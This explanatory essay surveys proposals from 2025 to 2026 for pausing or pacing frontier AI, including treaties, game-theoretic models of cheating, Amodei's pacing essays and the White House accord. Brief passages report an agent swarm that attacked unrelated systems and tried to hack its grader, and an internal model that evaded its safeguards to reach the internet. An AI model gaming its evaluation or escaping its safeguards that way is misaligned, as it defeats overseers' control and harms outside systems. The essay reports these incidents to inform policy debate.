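MIRI's limit of 16 chips follows from its limit on training. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times that much computation, by the estimates Scher and colleagues cite. People could keep using existing models. Under the draft, countries would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

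Plan A allows more AI development than its mid-2030s pause suggests. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that training stops near the start of the deal and resumes under joint regulation after long negotiations. Developers stop again when their systems match top human experts. Those systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centers while other AIs and people watch for attempts to escape or deceive. Thomas Larsen, one of the planners, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Even so, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and a United States where only 8 percent of people have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who wants a pause to protect jobs or social stability would be unlikely to consider this a pause.

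The planners prefer this route because they don't expect a complete halt to last. They think even a well-run halt might collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. The START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years, and a long halt also gives secret projects more time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on early human-level AI to solve alignment, because it might be neither trustworthy nor controllable. They also want to stop before anyone trains such a system, since governments would afterward have to control its use as well as its training. Belrose and her opponents had much the same dispute in 2023, over whether safety researchers learn more from working with stronger models or from having more time. The planners recognize this and say that anyone who expects the deal to be stable, and doubts that stronger models would help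 early on, should prefer the halt.

Building more chips also makes a collapse of Plan A more dangerous, because both countries would resume the race with far more compute than they had in 2029 and could move faster than before. The planners would therefore put each side's new data centers within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese site, and China would destroy its own chips before losing them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Larsen acknowledges that the expansion is worthwhile only if this threat is reliable, verification works and covert projects are a serious concern.

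### How an agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how eight earlier sets of treaties, including agreements on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, can end. None specifies what the parties must achieve before the treaty lapses. Their rules on ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, and notes that this alone would not pause AI, since data and algorithms would keep improving. He recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit that must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw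 in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one.

The conditions are difficult to write. A council of experts might judge the danger differently from the governments. Companies might learn to pass a specific test without making their systems safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits might stage an accident. Finke would postpone the choice until people have seen how the restrictions work, which makes it important what happens if governments still can't agree. Under his scheme, a government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and every extension until the agreement ends, which could lead to a race. The restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to remain until the danger has passed, so continued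 disagreement would prolong the halt, possibly indefinitely.

### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models when two countries would keep such an agreement. In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader and improves both through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

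A simplified version of the model shows where the doubling comes from. The ratio of the follower's catch-up time to the original lag is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the speed at which the follower learns from the leader divided by the speed of its own research, both measured when the leader halts. If the follower learns from the leader about four times as fast as it discovers things itself, the ratio is about 2. If it learns nothing from the leader, the ratio is 1, so catching up takes no longer than the original lag.

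When both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but they keep adding chips. This is another form of the compute overhang problem, because a country that breaks the agreement later has more compute to use. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The follower would then need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it waited until month 12, and 5.74 months if it waited until month 24. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on.

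Gan then gives each country a score of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating without a response, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A country caught cheating in time returns to the race and scores 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because its expected score is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5, the same as for mutual restraint. The shorter the time available, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 points to each country, the difference between the scores for mutual restraint and a race.

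| Cost of monitoring | Catch-up time needed for cooperation | How long cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 months | To month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | To month 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 13.79 months | Not even at the start |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the game stops applying after month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that point. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation at the baseline cost would hold until month 25.5. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the baseline cost.

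The model's inputs are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. The model is more useful for showing what makes an agreement last than for predicting a date. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9, which suggests that a pause on training would last longer if it also limited new chips. Plan A calls for a five-year pause and many new chips, so it would need very cheap monitoring or a convincing threat to destroy the compute.

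Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. In Gan's model, 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader, but that figure partly reflects estimates by Kokotajlo's own group, so it isn't independent support. Gan also finds that the form of a domestic slowdown matters. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises the overall probability of catastrophe in the model from 80 to 97 percent, because it delays the leader late in the process and lets the follower catch up when both systems are most dangerous.

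### Protection before danger

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of attack will become possible in year 5 and the defense against it in year 8, leaving the world exposed for three years. If all research goes at half speed, the attack arrives in year 10 and the defense in year 16, so the exposure lasts six years. If all research goes twice as fast, the exposure lasts a year and a half but begins sooner. Changing the overall speed never puts the defense first, but moving people and money from work on the attack to work on the defense might.

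Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. Under this framework, a pause on frontier training that lets safety research continue is a form of differential technology development, and so is allocating compute to safety work, which Sastry and colleagues discuss.

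Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned the idea into a political program in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc." The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He was partly responding to "effective accelerationism," a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin also wanted faster progress, but in things that protect people without putting one authority in control, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

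A developer could try something similar inside a single model by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent, and that the developer's previous model scored 30 percent. The removal would then cancel only a sixth of the 60-point improvement. A model good at programming may work out much of what it needs for hacking anyway. If the developer published the model's weights, other people could try to train the missing skills back in.

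Dangerous and protective technologies are also hard to separate. Defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers, but to repair them, so a model that is worse at hacking may also be worse at security. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may remain much cheaper than any defense. Even where defense eventually wins, as they think it might in computer security, attackers may have an advantage until everyone has repaired their systems.

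Someone also has to choose which technologies to speed up. A developer can choose for its own model, but a government that chose for a whole industry could favor its friends or guess wrong. Buterin prefers decentralized tools partly for this reason, but in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he also suggested a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if stronger measures became necessary. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to stop a rival and carry on alone.

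## Official race policy and the AI companies' call to slow down, 2025 to 2026

Any shared slowdown needs the cooperation of the United States government, which committed itself to racing in 2025. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). In its opening statement, President Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

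Three months later, a new statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. This was far more than the six-month pause the institute's 2023 letter had asked for. The prohibition had no fixed term, and its conditions might never be met. The statement was narrower than the letter in one respect, because it left developers free to train models more powerful than the current ones as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, though nobody knows exactly where that point lies.

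### What it means to lead

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed the premise of the American policy in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of China racing to build superintelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked what leading in AI would mean. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argued that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. A system for cyberattacks that American defenders could neither detect nor recover from would be a serious advantage, but a lead in benchmark scores might disappear with the next release. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews, however good their software is.

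Bauschard was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Amodei's first reason was that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with alignment that American companies were carefully avoiding. His second was that if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard saw a contradiction, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but seems to expect it to obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, since Amodei's first reason covers AI that escapes control and his second covers AI that obeys Beijing.

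Bauschard's other objection, that a large lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent, is harder to answer. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became lasting. But he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He wants people who invoke the race to specify which capability is at stake, how large the gap would be and how long it would last.

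### The employees' request

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help in slowing down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this process as a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

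The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "pacing" automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing progress without halting it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. These statements are consistent with a belief that they are in the assurance game described earlier, where each side would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the necessary mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

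### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two developments had convinced him. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

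Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models offer much more to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose made a similar argument against pausing in 2023, saying that researchers need capable models to study. Amodei now uses this point to argue for slowing down, much as supporters of a surgical pause did in the same debate.

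His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
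2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

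Amodei wants more time than the first two steps can safely provide. Bauschard reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports him as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Democracies acting alone could therefore gain a year at most, and doing so would use up their whole lead. To gain two years, they would need to lengthen the lead or have China slow down too. Amodei wants to try both, by keeping export controls on chips while coordinating with China. Beijing may be reluctant to cooperate with a government that is deliberately holding back China's AI industry.

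### Can outsiders hold a company to its word?

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would depend on the people they are supposed to check if they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers and the money came from Anthropic's funders, but would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth as much. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in scandal.

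Karpf's larger objection was to the industry setting its own pace. He believed Amodei was sincere, but observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that his proposals all benefited Anthropic. Karpf wanted public authorities to take charge, and pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

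METR's reviews in the fall give his objection some support, since Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. The access was still useful without legal force, because METR published criticism of the company's risk report that an outsider could not have written. By the end of November, staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside Anthropic, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

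### Answers from the industry and the White House

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. ABC News reports that he expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

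Parekh lists Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the other early supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins."

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

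- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the danger that it hacks other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

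The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements and gives nobody a new power to fine a company or stop its work if it breaks its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The four layers also don't limit how fast a company trains new models, which helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times'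 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

### Amodei's second essay

On November 30, Amodei asked for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable." He did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

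He proposed five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
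4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second and third principles would answer part of Karpf's objection, because evaluators would have legal backing and testers could stop a company. The law would still have to specify who pays them. Amodei also wanted states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

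Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to carry out the fifth principle. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block new models until the companies have suitable safeguards. He preferred blocking models because it would give companies that want to continue a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could authorize a federal center for AI standards to decide when a pause is necessary. This resembles the if-then commitments of the scaling policies, except that a government agency would judge whether a company had met the conditions.

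### How the speed limit would work

Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme, companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, a model could build its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human involvement or understanding. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period to keep companies away from that second extreme. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

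The rule matters more as research gets faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the newest model's help. A 90-day wait lengthens this to at most 210 days, or 1.75 times as long. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it to at most 120 days, or four times as long. However fast research becomes, a 90-day wait limits the company to about four generations a year in which each model helps build the next. The actual delay may be shorter because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

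The rule does not limit how much better each generation can be. It also depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable, since a company could try to advance in steps that are each too small to trigger the wait.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This would allow about 26 generations a year, so at present it hardly slows anything. Parekh notes that the company may use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. This gives protective research a short head start, a small-scale form of differential technological development.

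Anthropic also postponed initial training of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. It was also moving more than 100 staff members to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

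### Critics who want Anthropic to stop

Häggström called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he had hoped for. Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own. Häggström thinks it should, because he believes anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

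His argument challenges the scores in the two games described earlier, where holding back alone is the worst result. If you think your own project may well kill everyone, you may prefer to stop even if a rival continues, as long as stopping delays the catastrophe or makes it less likely. Scott Alexander had recently argued against stopping unilaterally, and Buterin and Mowshowitz had defended it in reply. They disagree partly about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Stopping would gain little time if competitors quickly took its place, but even then it might persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real.

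Mowshowitz also criticized the essay's underlying strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, since he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He added that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would be less powerful. But Mowshowitz supported much of the proposed law, including the freedom for states to go further.

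Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the DealBook Summit in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to existing models while they made them more secure and helped repair vital infrastructure. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

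Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state." Enforcement would not require that at first, because inspectors could watch the few data centers big enough for the largest training runs. But Hendrycks wants the pause to be indefinite, so his proposal has the same problem as MIRI's draft treaty. As algorithms improve, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, restrict research or end the pause.
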